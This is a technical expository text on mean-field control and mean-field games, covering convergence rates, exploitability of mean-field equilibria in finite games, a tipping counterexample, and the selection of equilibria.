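Suppose agents in a plane all start at the origin and move for one unit of time. Each agent incurs a penalty of half its squared speed per unit of time, and the team receives a reward equal to the final distance of its average position from the origin. In MFC, all agents move in the same direction at speed 1, so the penalty minus the reward is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. All directions are equally good, so V has a kink at the origin.

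A finite team can do better. Random noise moves its average position slightly away from the origin, and the team can continue in whichever direction that happens to be. If each agent's noise has variance 2 per unit of time in each coordinate, an exact calculation (the Cole-Hopf transformation, which turns the Bellman equation into a heat equation) gives

V − V_N ≈ ln(πN)/N

This is 0.057 for 100 agents and 0.0010 for 10,000. A team that chooses its direction in advance does not react to where the population has gone, so it loses most of the benefit. It gains only about 1/N from the noise, or 0.01 with 100 agents.

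If the team instead starts at a distance ρ from the origin, the best direction is clear, and the difference is about ln(1 + 1/ρ)/N. This difference is of order 1/N for any fixed ρ, but the constant grows as the starting point approaches the kink at the origin.

Cardaliaguet, Jackson and colleagues (2023) prove in *Sharp convergence rates for mean field control* that, for smooth but non-convex costs, the optimal plan is unique and stable from an open and dense set of starting times and distributions. The error is of order 1/N on any compact part of this set, with a constant that depends on the part. With somewhat smoother costs, the optimal controls converge at the same rate.

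The worst case over all starting points is less clear. Daudin, Delarue and Jackson had proved an upper bound of order 1/√N for sufficiently smooth costs, and the 2023 paper calls this the best possible. Its argument relies on problems like the one above, in which costs depend only on the average position. The team then behaves like a single particle with noise of order 1/N, and mathematicians long believed that the error for such a particle could be as large as the square root of the noise level. Chaintron and Daudin (2025), in *Optimal rate of convergence in the vanishing viscosity*, proved that the error is at most of order (log N)/N under convexity conditions on the cost of control, and that this rate is optimal, so the argument that 1/√N is the best possible fails. They conclude that the true rate for the full mean-field problem lies somewhere in the range from (log N)/N to 1/√N, and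 leave open where.

### Costs that depend on fine detail

If costs are only Lipschitz in the distribution, the answer depends on the dimension. The distance between two distributions here is the transport distance, the average distance that one has to move agents to turn one distribution into the other. Munoz (2026), in *The optimal rate of convergence in mean field control*, finds the optimal rates for this class, without any convexity in the distribution:

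| Dimension d | Order of the error | With N = 10,000, before constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−4/7), up to a small logarithmic factor | 0.005 |
| 2 | √(log N)/√N | 0.030 |
| 3 | N^(−1/3) | 0.046 |
| 6 | N^(−1/6) | 0.22 |

These worst-case rates have matching lower bounds, whereas earlier methods left a large gap. In three dimensions, the best exponent for the hard direction was previously about 2/15 and is now 1/3.

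The lower bound for three or more dimensions comes from the spacing between points. N points in a d-dimensional cube are about N^(−1/d) apart, even when spaced as evenly as possible. If the cost is the distance between the population and a uniform distribution, an infinite population can reduce it to zero, but N agents cannot get below order N^(−1/d). In six dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times as many agents.

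For the hard direction, Munoz takes any N-agent control, fixes one realisation of the noise, and replaces each agent with a small cloud containing 1/N of the population's mass. Each cloud moves at its agent's chosen velocity but spreads out smoothly where the agent would be jolted at random. At short intervals, Munoz redivides the total mass among the agents so that each agent's portion is close to it. No mass moves in this step, so it adds no cost. Together, the clouds form an admissible plan for the infinite population, with an expected cost close to the team's. V cannot be higher than that cost, which proves the inequality.

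One dimension is the exception because the agents there gain by coordinating. Independent agents approximate a target distribution with an error of order 1/√N, while evenly placed agents reduce the error to order 1/N. But noise keeps scattering the agents, and holding them in place takes effort. In Munoz's construction, a restoring force of strength s leaves an error of order (Ns)^(−1/3) and requires effort of order (s/N)², ignoring logarithms. These balance at s = N^(5/7), where both are of order N^(−4/7). The improvement over independent copies of the MFC policy is only a factor of N^(1/14), or about 1.9 for 10,000 agents.

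For sufficiently smooth costs, Daudin, Delarue and Jackson's upper bound on the error of MFC is of order 1/√N in every dimension. The slow rates arise when the cost depends on the fine detail of where agents are, as it does for a swarm of robots that must cover a volume evenly. MFC can be accurate with far fewer agents when the cost depends smoothly on a few population averages, such as mean position or mean energy use.

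## How accurately a mean-field equilibrium holds in a finite game

When agents are selfish, the error that matters is exploitability. The standard guarantee for MFGs is that if all N agents use a mean-field equilibrium policy, exploitability goes to zero as N grows. For any ε > 0, the policies therefore form an ε-Nash equilibrium once N is large enough. The guarantee limits only what an agent can gain by changing its policy alone, so an equilibrium that is bad for everybody can satisfy it perfectly, as "always take B" does in the two-road example.

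A mean-field equilibrium usually has positive exploitability in a finite game, and the size depends on the rewards. In the earlier server example, each user picks server A with probability 0.75 in equilibrium. With N users, the expected delay is 0.75 + 0.375/N for a user who follows the equilibrium and 0.75 + 0.25/N for one who always picks A, so exploitability is 1/(8N). Delays are straight-line functions of the shares, so random fluctuations cancel on average, and the 1/N terms come only from the user's own contribution to congestion.

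Fluctuations no longer cancel if the travel time has a kink. Suppose road A always takes 1 unit of time, and road B takes 1 + (x − 1/2) when its share x of the drivers is below one half, but 1 + 2(x − 1/2) when it is above. In the only mean-field equilibrium, every driver picks a road by flipping a fair coin. With N drivers, x typically differs from one half by about 0.4/√N, and a share above one half lengthens the trip on B by twice as much as an equally large shortfall shortens it. Road B therefore takes about 1 + 0.2/√N on average. A driver who always takes A saves about 0.1/√N compared with flipping a coin, or 0.01 with 100 drivers.

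### Everyone complies, or one agent deviates

Let π̂ be an equilibrium policy and μ the flow it generates. Write J_N(π′; π̂) for the expected total reward of one agent that uses π′ while the other N − 1 agents use π̂. The proof of the guarantee compares the finite game with the mean field twice:

- **Everyone complies:** J_N(π̂; π̂) is within e₁ of J(π̂, μ).
- **One agent deviates:** J_N(π′; π̂) is within e₂ of J(π′, μ), whatever π′ is.

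Then

J_N(π′; π̂) ≤ J(π′, μ) + e₂ ≤ J(π̂, μ) + e₂ ≤ J_N(π̂; π̂) + e₁ + e₂

The middle step is the equilibrium condition. No deviation gains more than e₁ + e₂, so it remains to show that both errors are small. A learning algorithm usually finds only an approximate equilibrium. If the policy's exploitability in the mean field is δ, the middle step holds only to within δ, and the bound becomes δ + e₁ + e₂.

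In MFC, the error bound had to hold for every policy the whole team might use. Here N − 1 agents always use π̂, so the proof only has to control the flow that π̂ generates.

In the first comparison, all agents are alike, so each agent's expected reward equals the population's average reward. That average depends only on the empirical distribution, which converges to μ by propagation of chaos.

The second comparison is harder because the deviator is not a typical agent. It shifts the empirical distribution, at first by at most 2/N, which also affects how the others move. The deviator's own movements depend on the actual distribution instead of μ. Even if those distributions are close at every step, small differences in the deviator's transition probabilities can add up over many steps, so the distribution of its own state can end up far from what the mean-field model predicts.

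### Convergence without a rate

Huang, Malhamé and Caines first carried out this programme for general nonlinear games in continuous time. They showed that the gain from deviating is of order 1/√N, according to Djete and Touzi's *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026).

*Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, 2016) proves the base result in discrete time, allowing infinitely many states and unbounded costs. The main assumptions are that the set of actions is compact, that costs and transition probabilities vary continuously, and that costs grow at a limited rate. A small change in the population's distribution must also have a small effect on costs and transitions, uniformly over all states and actions. Under these conditions, the paper proves that a mean-field equilibrium exists and that, when all N agents use it,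 exploitability goes to zero as N grows.

Saldi and colleagues' proof works forward in time. If the empirical distribution is close to μ_t at time t, then by continuity its expected value at time t+1 is close to μ_{t+1}, and by the law of large numbers the realized distribution is close to that expected value when N is large. To allow for a deviator, they separate it from the other N − 1 agents and show that leaving it out changes the empirical distribution by an amount that vanishes as N grows. The proof allows the deviator's policy to change with N, which is necessary because the best deviation against 100 agents may differ from the best one against 10,000. Since the argument uses only continuity, it gives no convergence rate.

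Saldi and colleagues restrict deviators to policies based on the time and the agent's own current state, and call the result an approximate Markov-Nash equilibrium. In an infinite population, this restriction does not hurt a deviator, because how the distribution evolves is known in advance, so watching it provides no new information. In a finite game, an agent might profit from watching how the actual distribution fluctuates. Djete and Touzi's continuous-time theorem allows deviators to react to every agent's starting state and past random shocks, and the gain from deviating still goes to zero as the number of agents grows.

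### Gains for every agent

Most of these results bound a deviator's gain averaged over its starting state. An average gain of 0.01 could mean that every agent can gain 0.01, or that 1% of the agents can gain 1 each and the rest nothing. Djete and Touzi rule out the second possibility in large populations by proving that the largest gain available to any agent, calculated given that agent's own starting state, goes to zero as the population grows.

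They note that this adds nothing when the state space is compact, as it is with finitely many states. It matters when starting states have no upper limit, as with wealth. Suppose agents respond to the population's average position. An agent that starts at distance N from the origin then moves the average of N agents by 1, so its effect does not shrink as N grows.

The number of agents the theorem covers therefore depends on how strongly the dynamics respond to outliers. The usual Lipschitz condition measures the distance between two distributions by the p-th power of how far agents must move to turn one into the other, with p at least 1. Under this condition, the result covers all agents that start within N^δ of the origin, for any δ below 1/p. With p = 1 and δ = 1/2, the radius is 1,000 for a million agents. Djete and Touzi also consider a stricter Lipschitz condition, under which moving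 one agent changes the distribution by at most 1/N no matter how far it goes, and the result then covers every agent.

Usually no agent starts in the uncovered region. For example, among a million draws from a standard normal distribution, the farthest is typically about 5 from the origin. More generally, the continuous-time theorem assumes that starting states are independent and have a finite moment of some order q above p. So for any δ between 1/q and 1/p, the probability that any agent starts outside the radius goes to zero as the number of agents grows.

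The theorem assumes a bounded drift, independent noise that agents cannot control, and a fixed time horizon. Djete and Touzi also prove a one-period version, in which the agents' final states affect one another within the period. This version requires an agent's response to the distribution to have a Lipschitz constant below 1, because otherwise small disturbances could reinforce themselves. Neither version gives a rate, so neither shows how many agents are enough.

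### Upper bounds

Yardim and colleagues give explicit rates for finite sets of states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and Lipschitz rewards and transitions. Their first game lasts H periods without discounting. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the population operator, the exploitability of a mean-field equilibrium policy is at most of order

H² (1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)√N) if L ≠ 1, and H³/√N if L = 1

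The powers of H come from the two comparisons. Let e_t be the expected distance between the empirical distribution and μ_t. The sampling error in a single step is at most 1.25 |S|/√N, and these errors accumulate as described earlier:

e_t ≤ (1 + L + … + L^t) × 1.25 |S|/√N

When everyone complies, the reward in period t is off by at most a constant times e_t. When one agent deviates, its reward in period t is off by at most

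L_r e_t + ½ K_μ (e_0 + e_1 + … + e_{t−1})

The first term is the direct effect of the distribution on the reward. The second is the accumulated effect on the deviator's position. In each earlier period, the error in the distribution changed the deviator's transition probabilities by at most K_μ times that error. The deviator's influence on the others adds smaller terms of order 1/N. Summing over all periods gives one factor of H for the periods and another for the accumulated errors. At L = 1, e_t can grow in proportion to t, which gives a third factor of H.

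As in MFC, the constants make the bound weak for moderate populations. The constants of Yardim and colleagues give a bound of about 1,930/√N for a game with ten states, ten periods, L = 1, K_μ = 0.1 and rewards that change by at most 1 per unit change in the distribution. With 10,000 agents, the bound is about 19, although no agent can earn more than 10 in total. It falls to 1 at about 3.7 million agents.

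For stationary equilibria with discount factor γ, they prove a bound of order

(1 − γ)^(−3)/√N

if the population operator is non-expansive, which means that it never increases the distance between two distributions, whatever the policy. The agents start independently from the stationary distribution, and the error can then grow by at most one sampling error per step. At γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)^(−3) is a million. Ignoring other constants, it takes 10^12 agents to bring the bound down to 1, in a game where total rewards can reach 100.

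The earlier results that Yardim and colleagues compare include no convergence rate for stationary games with finitely many states. For agents that move continuously in d dimensions, the comparison lists Carmona and Delarue's rate of N^(−1/(d+4)), which is 0.22 for 10,000 agents in a plane.

### A population that tips to one side

For L above 1, the finite-horizon bound grows exponentially with H. In the infection example, this kind of growth came from applying the worst slope at every step, not from the error itself. Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions in which the error does grow exponentially with H.

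The two main states are Left and Right, and each agent starts in each with probability 1/2. An agent at Left chooses action A or B and moves to LA or LB. An agent at Right likewise moves to RA or RB. These four states record the agent's side and action so that rewards can depend on them. In the next step all agents return to Left or Right, so a round takes two steps.

An agent's own side and action have no influence on where it returns. If x is the share of agents on the left, every agent independently goes to Left with probability

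ω(x) = 1/2 + 8(x − 1/2)

cut off at 0 and 1, and otherwise to Right. In an infinite population x starts at exactly 1/2, so ω is 1/2 and the population stays evenly split forever.

Agents earn rewards once per round. The reward for action A is the share of agents on one's own side, divided by the larger of the two sides' shares. Action B's reward uses the share on the opposite side instead. With an even split, both actions give a reward of 1. If everyone is on the left, A gives 1 and B gives 0. Agents also get a small bonus for choosing the action that fewer agents on their side choose, and another that settles a choice on the way back that has no further consequences.

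With an even split, A and B differ only in the small bonus, which leads agents to use both equally often. So for every horizon, the unique mean-field equilibrium has every agent flip a fair coin between A and B. Each agent expects to earn 1 per round, excluding bonuses.

A finite population almost never splits evenly. The share on the left has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N at the start, and each round multiplies the imbalance by about 8. The table shows the share of agents on the larger side if the first imbalance is one standard deviation and there is no further sampling noise:

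| Agents | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 50.5% | 54% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 million | 50.05% | 50.4% | 53.2% | 75.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 trillion | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.03% | 50.2% | 51.6% | 63.1% | 100% |

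Going from a million agents to a trillion delays the tipping by only three rounds. Starting with exactly half the agents on each side would not prevent the tipping, because the agents choose their next sides independently and the split is uneven one round later. Once all agents are on one side, ω is 0 or 1 and they stay there.

After that, an agent that keeps flipping its coin earns 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, while one that always chooses A earns 1 every round. More generally, if x is now the share on the larger side, choosing A instead of flipping the coin gains on average

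2(x − 1/2)²/x

per round. This is zero for an even split and 1/2 once everybody is on the same side.

The mean-field model predicts that every agent earns 50 and that nobody can gain by deviating. In the finite game with a million agents and 100 steps, agents that comply earn only about 27, and the deviator gains about 23 in total.

### Why the required population grows exponentially

An imbalance of order 1/√N reaches order 1 after about log₈ √N rounds, which is log₈ N steps. From then on, the deviator gains 1/2 per round, or 1/4 per step. Its total gain is therefore roughly

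(H − log₈ N)/4

when H is larger than log₈ N. To keep this small compared with H, log₈ N has to be close to H, so N has to be close to 8^H.

The rigorous result has a smaller base because it has to allow for sampling noise that works against the imbalance. Yardim and colleagues show that the first imbalance is at least one standard deviation with probability at least 1/10. Given such a start, it grows by a factor of at least 5 per round until the population tips, with probability at least 9/10. If either event fails, the process effectively gets another try. The expected number of rounds until everyone is on one side is then at most 23 + (5/9) log₅ N, which makes exploitability at least about

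H/4 − 24 − (5/9) log₅ N

apart from the small bonuses. For large H, this is of order H as long as N is at most 2^H. Their theorem therefore states that either N is at least of order 2^H or exploitability is at least of order H. At a horizon of 50 steps, 2^H is about 10^15. The proof's constants are loose, though. For a million agents the expression above is positive only beyond about 115 steps, whereas the direct calculation already gives a gain of 23 at 100 steps.

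All of this is consistent with the standard guarantee, which fixes H and lets N go to infinity. Over ten steps, a deviator gains about 0.7 with a million agents and about 0.00002 with a trillion. But for each additional step, the population must grow by a constant factor to keep the gain equally small.

### The lower bound with discounting

For stationary equilibria, Yardim and colleagues change the game so that agents go mostly to the right when most of them are on the left, and mostly to the left when most are on the right. The imbalance then swings from side to side as it grows, and an even split is the only stationary split. The slope is 3 instead of 8, and the proof relies on the imbalance growing by a factor of 2 per round.

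Under that growth, the imbalance reaches order 1 after log₂ √N rounds, or log₂ N steps. Discounting multiplies a reward received at that time by

γ^(log₂ N) = N^(−log₂(1/γ))

For γ above 1/√2, or about 0.71, the lower bound on exploitability is of order N^(log₂ γ), so doubling the population N multiplies it by γ. At γ = 1/√2, this order equals the usual 1/√N. The bound shrinks much more slowly when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.99, it takes 69 doublings of the population to halve the bound.

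| Discount factor γ | Lower bound for a million agents, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.012 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 |

For comparison, 1/√N is 0.001 for a million agents. The table lists discount factors at the time of tipping. After tipping, a deviator earns 1 per round and a compliant agent earns 1/2, so a deviator gains roughly half the listed figure times the total reward the mean-field model predicts. This is about 18% of that total at γ = 0.95 and 41% at γ = 0.99.

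Unlike the finite-horizon theorem, this one describes a different game for each N, because one of the small bonuses has to shrink exponentially as N grows. It therefore does not establish that a fixed game has this slow rate at all population sizes.

### What prevents tipping

The simplest safeguard is a model in which the population can affect an agent's rewards, for example through crowding, but not its transitions. Yardim and colleagues point out that work on finite-horizon games typically makes this assumption, and that it rules out their counterexample because it makes the population operator non-expansive.

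In this case, exploitability is at most of order H/√N, which improves on their general H³/√N bound. If all agents comply and start independently, their states remain independent, so sampling error in the distribution does not accumulate across periods. A deviator also moves exactly as it would in the mean field. Both comparisons therefore have an error of order 1/√N per period, or H/√N over the H periods.

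Contraction also prevents tipping, even when transitions depend on the population. If L is below 1, the error in the distribution never exceeds 1/(1 − L) times a single sampling error, and the finite-horizon bound becomes H²/√N for a fixed L. In the discounted game, the same calculation replaces (1 − γ)^(−3) with (1 − γ)^(−2), because the error no longer builds up over time.

The bound based on L can still be large when the actual error is small. If we change the slope in the tipping game from 8 to 0.8, the formula K_μ + K_s/2 + K_a/2 gives L = 0.8 + 1 + 1 = 2.8, so the general bound still grows exponentially with the horizon. But each round now shrinks an imbalance by a fifth before adding new noise. The variance of the share on the left settles at about 0.69/N, and always choosing A gains only about 2.8/N per round. For a million agents over 100 steps, the total gain is 0.00014, compared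 with 23 in the original game. The equilibrium's accuracy depends on whether errors grow along the path the population actually follows. One can test this by simulating N agents and training a best response for one of them.

A short horizon or heavy discounting also helps, because the game ends, or its rewards become heavily discounted, before the imbalance has grown. In the tipping game, a short horizon is one well below log₈ N steps, which is 6.6 for a million agents and 13.3 for a trillion.

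### Reacting to the actual distribution

Agents can't stop the tipping in the original game, because their actions don't affect which side they go to. The split between Left and Right therefore evolves the same way under every policy, a fact Yardim and colleagues use in their proof. But the agents lose reward only because they keep choosing actions by coin flip after the population has tipped.

Agents that see the distribution can avoid the loss completely. If those on the larger side choose A and those on the smaller side choose B, everyone earns 1 in every round, whatever the split. Apart from the bonuses, this is the most the game pays, so a planner would choose this rule and a selfish agent would have almost no reason to leave it. Even agents that see only their own state can do well over a long horizon. Yardim and colleagues remark that some time-independent policy has exploitability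 per step of at most order (log N)/H. "Always choose A" is such a policy because, apart from the bonuses, it is a best response once the population has tipped.

To correct the tipping itself, a planner would need actions that move agents between the sides. No theorem in the work above covers this case, but a rough calculation for a modified game is possible. Suppose that the planner observes the imbalance d = x − 1/2 in each round and can reassign a share u of all agents from the side that is about to become larger. The next imbalance is then

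8d − u + new sampling noise

If the planner sets u = 8d, only the new noise remains, so the imbalance never builds up. Its average size is 0.4/√N, so the planner has to reassign about 3.2/√N of the agents per round. That is 0.3% of the agents when N is a million, but about a third when N is 100.

The planner has to correct an imbalance early. If it can reassign at most a share c of the agents per round, it can reverse only imbalances smaller than c/7, because larger ones grow faster than it can reduce them. For c = 1%, the limit is 0.14%. With a million agents, that is about three standard deviations of the noise, so the planner would probably lose control within a few hundred rounds. With 100 million agents, it is almost 29 standard deviations, so losing control is practically impossible.

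A planner that relied only on the mean-field flow would never make these corrections, because the model predicts no imbalance. The MFC bounds for policies that react to the distribution don't capture the benefit of the corrections either, because they cannot show errors shrinking. Selfish agents might not make the corrections even if they saw the imbalance. If agents are individually penalized for changing sides, each would rather let others do it, as in the earlier team example with a small penalty for moving.

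## Finite-game equilibria that the mean-field game does not predict

The previous section showed that N agents who use the policy of a mean-field equilibrium gain little by deviating. The converse question is whether the agents' behaviour in Nash equilibria of the N-agent games approaches a mean-field equilibrium as N grows. Using an MFG to predict what many selfish agents will do relies on this convergence, which depends largely on what the agents observe and remember.

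A mean-field equilibrium can have low exploitability in the finite game and still be far from every exact Nash equilibrium. In the earlier team example, where 100 agents should split evenly between left and right, "all go left" is a mean-field equilibrium with an exploitability of only 0.0099. An agent prefers left exactly when it expects fewer than 49.5 of the other 99 to go left, so the expected number on the left is between 49.5 and 50.5 in every exact Nash equilibrium. As N grows, "all go left" becomes less exploitable, but no exact equilibrium gets closer to it. Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2018), in *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, warn that approximate and exact equilibria "may look quite different" in general.

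The converse is also harder to prove. The proof of the guarantee starts from one given policy, to which propagation of chaos applies, but a proof of the converse has to handle unknown policies that change with N and may react to every other agent's state. If one agent deviates, all the others may respond, and their responses can add up to a large change no matter how many agents there are.

### Agents that do not react to each other

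The problem is easiest when such responses are impossible. In *Discrete Mean Field Games*, Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019) study games with finitely many states and actions, where costs and transition rates vary continuously with the distribution. They call a policy local if it depends only on time and the agent's own state. They prove that if a sequence of local policies, one for each N, has exploitability by other local policies that goes to zero, then every subsequence has a further subsequence that converges to a mean-field equilibrium. If there is only one such equilibrium, the whole sequence converges to it.

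For agents that move continuously through space under random noise, the corresponding results concern open-loop policies, which may depend on the agents' random shocks but not on the resulting states. If one agent deviates, the shocks stay the same, so the other agents' actions do not change. Markus Fischer proved that open-loop equilibria converge to a mean-field equilibrium if the limiting flow of distributions is not random. Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria*, restates his earlier theorem, which drops this condition but allows a broader limit, a weak mean-field equilibrium.

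In a weak equilibrium, the flow may be random. Agents see how it has developed so far and respond optimally, and their responses reproduce it. For example, a coin toss that everyone sees could decide which of two ordinary equilibria the population follows. The randomness can also be what remains of the agents' individual noise as N grows, without any outside shock. Some weak equilibria are not mixtures of ordinary ones. Under Lacker's assumptions, the weak equilibria are exactly the limits of approximate open-loop equilibria as N grows.

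### The master equation and monotonicity

Closed-loop policies react to the other agents' states. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, proved the first general convergence theorem for them. Their main tool is a function U that gives the value of the game to an agent in any state, at any time and for any population distribution. In the discrete-time notation used earlier, its equation would be

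U_t(s, μ) = max_a { r(s, a, μ) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, μ) U_{t+1}(s′, Γ(μ, π_t)) }

This is the master equation, where π_t is the policy the population uses at μ, and the actions it prescribes must be maximising. The agent's ordinary Bellman equation covers only the distributions on one equilibrium flow, but the master equation also covers those the population could reach by chance. The master equation differs from the planner's Bellman equation because the agent chooses only its own action a and takes π_t as given.

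The proof substitutes U into the equations for the N-agent equilibrium. If U is smooth, it satisfies these equations up to an error that vanishes as N grows. The agents' values then differ from U by at most order 1/N on average, and their paths differ from those of independent mean-field agents by at most order N^(−1/(d+8)) in d dimensions. For 10,000 agents in two dimensions, the bound on paths is 0.40 before constants, much weaker than the 0.0001 for values.

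Monotonicity makes U smooth over long horizons. It is the earlier condition that crowding makes a state less attractive, except that the sum in its formula may now also be zero. Crowd-averse agents spread out, which stops small differences in the initial distribution from growing into different equilibria. The convergence proof uses only the smoothness of U, which also holds without monotonicity if the horizon is short enough.

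Cardaliaguet (2018), in *The convergence problem in mean field games with local coupling*, extends the theorem to costs that depend, in the limit, only on the population density at the agent's exact position. In the finite games, agents interact over a range that shrinks as N grows. The error bound is a power of 1/ln N. In the main example, the range has to shrink extremely slowly. For agents in a plane, it is proportional to (ln N)^(−β) with β below 1/228, and this factor is still above 0.98 for a million agents.

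### Closed-loop equilibria without uniqueness

Under Lacker's 2018 theorem, every limit of the finite games' approximate Nash equilibria is a weak mean-field equilibrium, even if agents base their actions on the entire history of everyone's positions. The theorem assumes a finite horizon, independent noise in every agent's movement, bounded and continuous rewards and dynamics, and a convexity condition. It does not require a smooth U or a unique mean-field equilibrium. If monotonicity and some further conditions make the weak mean-field equilibrium unique, the finite-game equilibria converge to it.

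The proof has to deal with agents whose deviations provoke strong reactions. Lacker shows that, in an averaged sense, not many agents can be this influential at once. He also proves a partial converse. Under an extra Lipschitz condition, every ordinary mean-field equilibrium is the limit of approximate closed-loop equilibria. He leaves open when this holds for weak mean-field equilibria.

Theorems showing that finite-game equilibria converge to a mean-field equilibrium require some kind of boundedness. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) gives an example in which the finite equilibria do not converge because part of the population moves off to infinity as N grows.

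### Punishing a deviator

Without noise, agents can see who has deviated and respond. By the folk theorem for repeated games, agents who are patient enough can sustain almost any outcome that they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the single round. They do this by threatening to return to that equilibrium if anyone deviates.

Doncel and colleagues apply this idea to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If c is the share of cooperators, a cooperator receives 2c in a round and a defector receives 1 + 2c. A defector always receives 1 more for a given c, so the only mean-field equilibrium is for everyone to defect, for a reward of 1 per round. In the finite game, N agents can instead cooperate until somebody defects, and defect forever after that. The first defector gains 1 − 2/N in that round and loses 1 in every later round. With a discount factor γ, those later losses total γ/(1 − γ), so nobody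 gains by defecting if γ is at least 1/2. The finite games therefore have an equilibrium with a reward of 2 per round for every N, and it does not converge to the mean-field equilibrium.

In the MFG, the same policy fails because one defector does not change c, so nobody reacts. The defector receives 3 per round while the rest receive 2. The threat works in the finite game only because the agents' behaviour jumps when c drops from 1 to 1 − 1/N. Doncel and colleagues note that continuity in the distribution is critical for convergence. If policies vary smoothly with c, a single defection changes the other agents' behaviour only slightly.

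Agents can sometimes sustain cooperation without memory. In a continuous-time version of the game, agents revise their choices one at a time, and each agent's state records its latest choice. The policy "cooperate if everyone is now cooperating, otherwise defect" therefore depends only on the current distribution of states. With a discount rate of 0.5, a cooperator's total cost is 2, while a deviator's is at least about 2.67 when N is large.

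Such cooperation normally fails when agents know which round is last, because everyone defects in that round, then in the one before it, and so on. But the threat can still work if a single round has two equilibria. Doncel and colleagues add a third action, "punish", so that "all defect" and "all punish" are both equilibria, with costs of 2 and 3 per agent. In a three-round version, agents could cooperate once at a cost of 1 and then defect twice, but punish twice if anyone defects in the first round. Following this plan costs an agent 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, while defecting in the first round costs 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. Every mean-field equilibrium costs each agent at least 6.

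### One mean-field equilibrium, many limits

Noise makes deviations harder to detect, but agents can still detect them if they watch each other for long enough. *An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2019) studies agents that move with independent noise and care only about their long-run average cost. Each agent's cost is the sum of a private cost, which depends on its own position and velocity, and a common cost F(m), which is the same for every agent. An agent in the MFG cannot influence F, so it minimises only its private cost, which gives exactly one mean-field equilibrium.

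In the N-agent game, each agent remembers everyone's past positions. Cardaliaguet and Rainer prove that the limits of the equilibrium costs then fill an interval. The interval runs from the planner's cost, which is included, up to the lowest possible private cost plus the maximum of F. The mean-field equilibrium's cost is strictly above the planner's unless F is constant. Selfish agents can therefore achieve the planner's result without a corrective charge, but they can also end up in outcomes worse than the mean-field equilibrium, unless that equilibrium is already at the top of the interval. Monotonicity does not prevent this. The monotonicity condition holds here because F is the same in every state, which makes the sum in the condition zero.

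To sustain a given cost, all agents follow a policy with a known long-run distribution of positions. After a trial period, they compare each agent's record with that distribution. If any record is too far off, everyone switches permanently to a policy that makes F nearly as large as possible. An agent cannot reduce its private cost by much without triggering this punishment.

A repeated version of the earlier team example, with a penalty of 0.01 each time an agent goes left, illustrates the method. In the mean-field equilibrium nobody goes left, and each agent's cost is 0.25 per period. The planner has each agent go left with probability 0.495, which reduces that cost to about 0.005. Suppose the agents all go right forever if any agent's record of how often it went left is more than 0.05 away from 0.495. An agent can then lower its cost by at most 0.0005 per period without being caught, whereas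 the punishment raises its cost by about 0.245 per period. After 3,600 periods, the tolerance of 0.05 is six standard deviations of a compliant agent's record, so even with a million agents, a first check at that point has only about a 0.2% chance of raising a false alarm.

If the game lasts only ten periods, a compliant agent has about a 0.1% chance of never going left. Among 10,000 compliant agents, around 11 will look like shirkers, so one real shirker is hard to detect. Punishing everybody whenever a suspect appears would end cooperation almost immediately, and adding agents makes this worse. This is why the ergodic example is compatible with Lacker's theorem, which also allows memory. The theorem holds the horizon fixed as N grows, while agents with a long-run average cost can lengthen the trial period as N grows without raising that cost.

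Cardaliaguet and Rainer do not show that agents without memory can sustain these outcomes. They say it is an open problem whether equilibria based only on current positions converge in the long-run average setting.

### Selection among several equilibria

Even without punishment, an MFG can have equilibria that finite games never approach. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) analyses a game whose agents have two states, 1 and −1. Each agent chooses its switching rate a, at a cost of a²/2 per unit of time. Let m be the share of agents in state 1 minus the share in state −1. When the game ends, agents in the majority gain |m| and agents in the minority lose |m|, so everyone wants to join the majority and monotonicity fails.

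With a deadline of T = 2 and 75% of the agents initially in state 1, their formulas give three mean-field equilibria:

| Final share in state 1 | Average cost per agent | Limit of the finite equilibria? |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | −0.78 | Yes |
| 41% | 0.02 | No |
| 12% | −0.31 | No |

Two of the three mean-field equilibria require the agents to expect the majority to switch sides, which then makes switching worthwhile. The N-agent game has only one symmetric equilibrium in policies that react to current states, and in it no agent in the majority ever switches, so the initial majority cannot shrink. Cecchin and colleagues prove that values converge at rate 1/N and paths at rate 1/√N, but the constants grow without bound as the initial split approaches 50–50. All three mean-field equilibria are still approximate Nash equilibria of the N-agent game when N is large.

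From an exactly even start, staying even is also a mean-field equilibrium. In simulations by Cecchin and colleagues, however, the population moves to either side with probability 1/2. They had not proved this for their model, but *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game* (Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom, 2018) proves a similar result for agents on a line. The agents start at zero and want to end on the same side as the population's average. There are three mean-field equilibria, labelled −1, 0 and 1. As N grows, the open-loop equilibria converge to a random choice between −1 and 1 with equal probability, which is a weak equilibrium. The agents' individual noise shifts their average by an amount of order 1/√N, and their responses amplify the shift.

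Choosing the mean-field equilibrium with the lowest cost for a typical agent would give the wrong prediction here, because it would select equilibrium 0. Averaging many simulations could also be misleading, because the average path is zero by symmetry even though almost no single run with a large N would stay there.

In a model of a bank run, Nutz and colleagues find mean-field equilibria that are not limits of finite-game equilibria. Each depositor receives a private signal and leaves once the signal plus a multiple of the share who have already left reaches a threshold. Suppose 10% of depositors leave in any case, 10% never leave, and the rest leave once the share who have left reaches a personal cutoff, with cutoffs spread evenly between 30% and 70%. The mean-field model then has equilibria with 10%, 50% and 90% of depositors gone.

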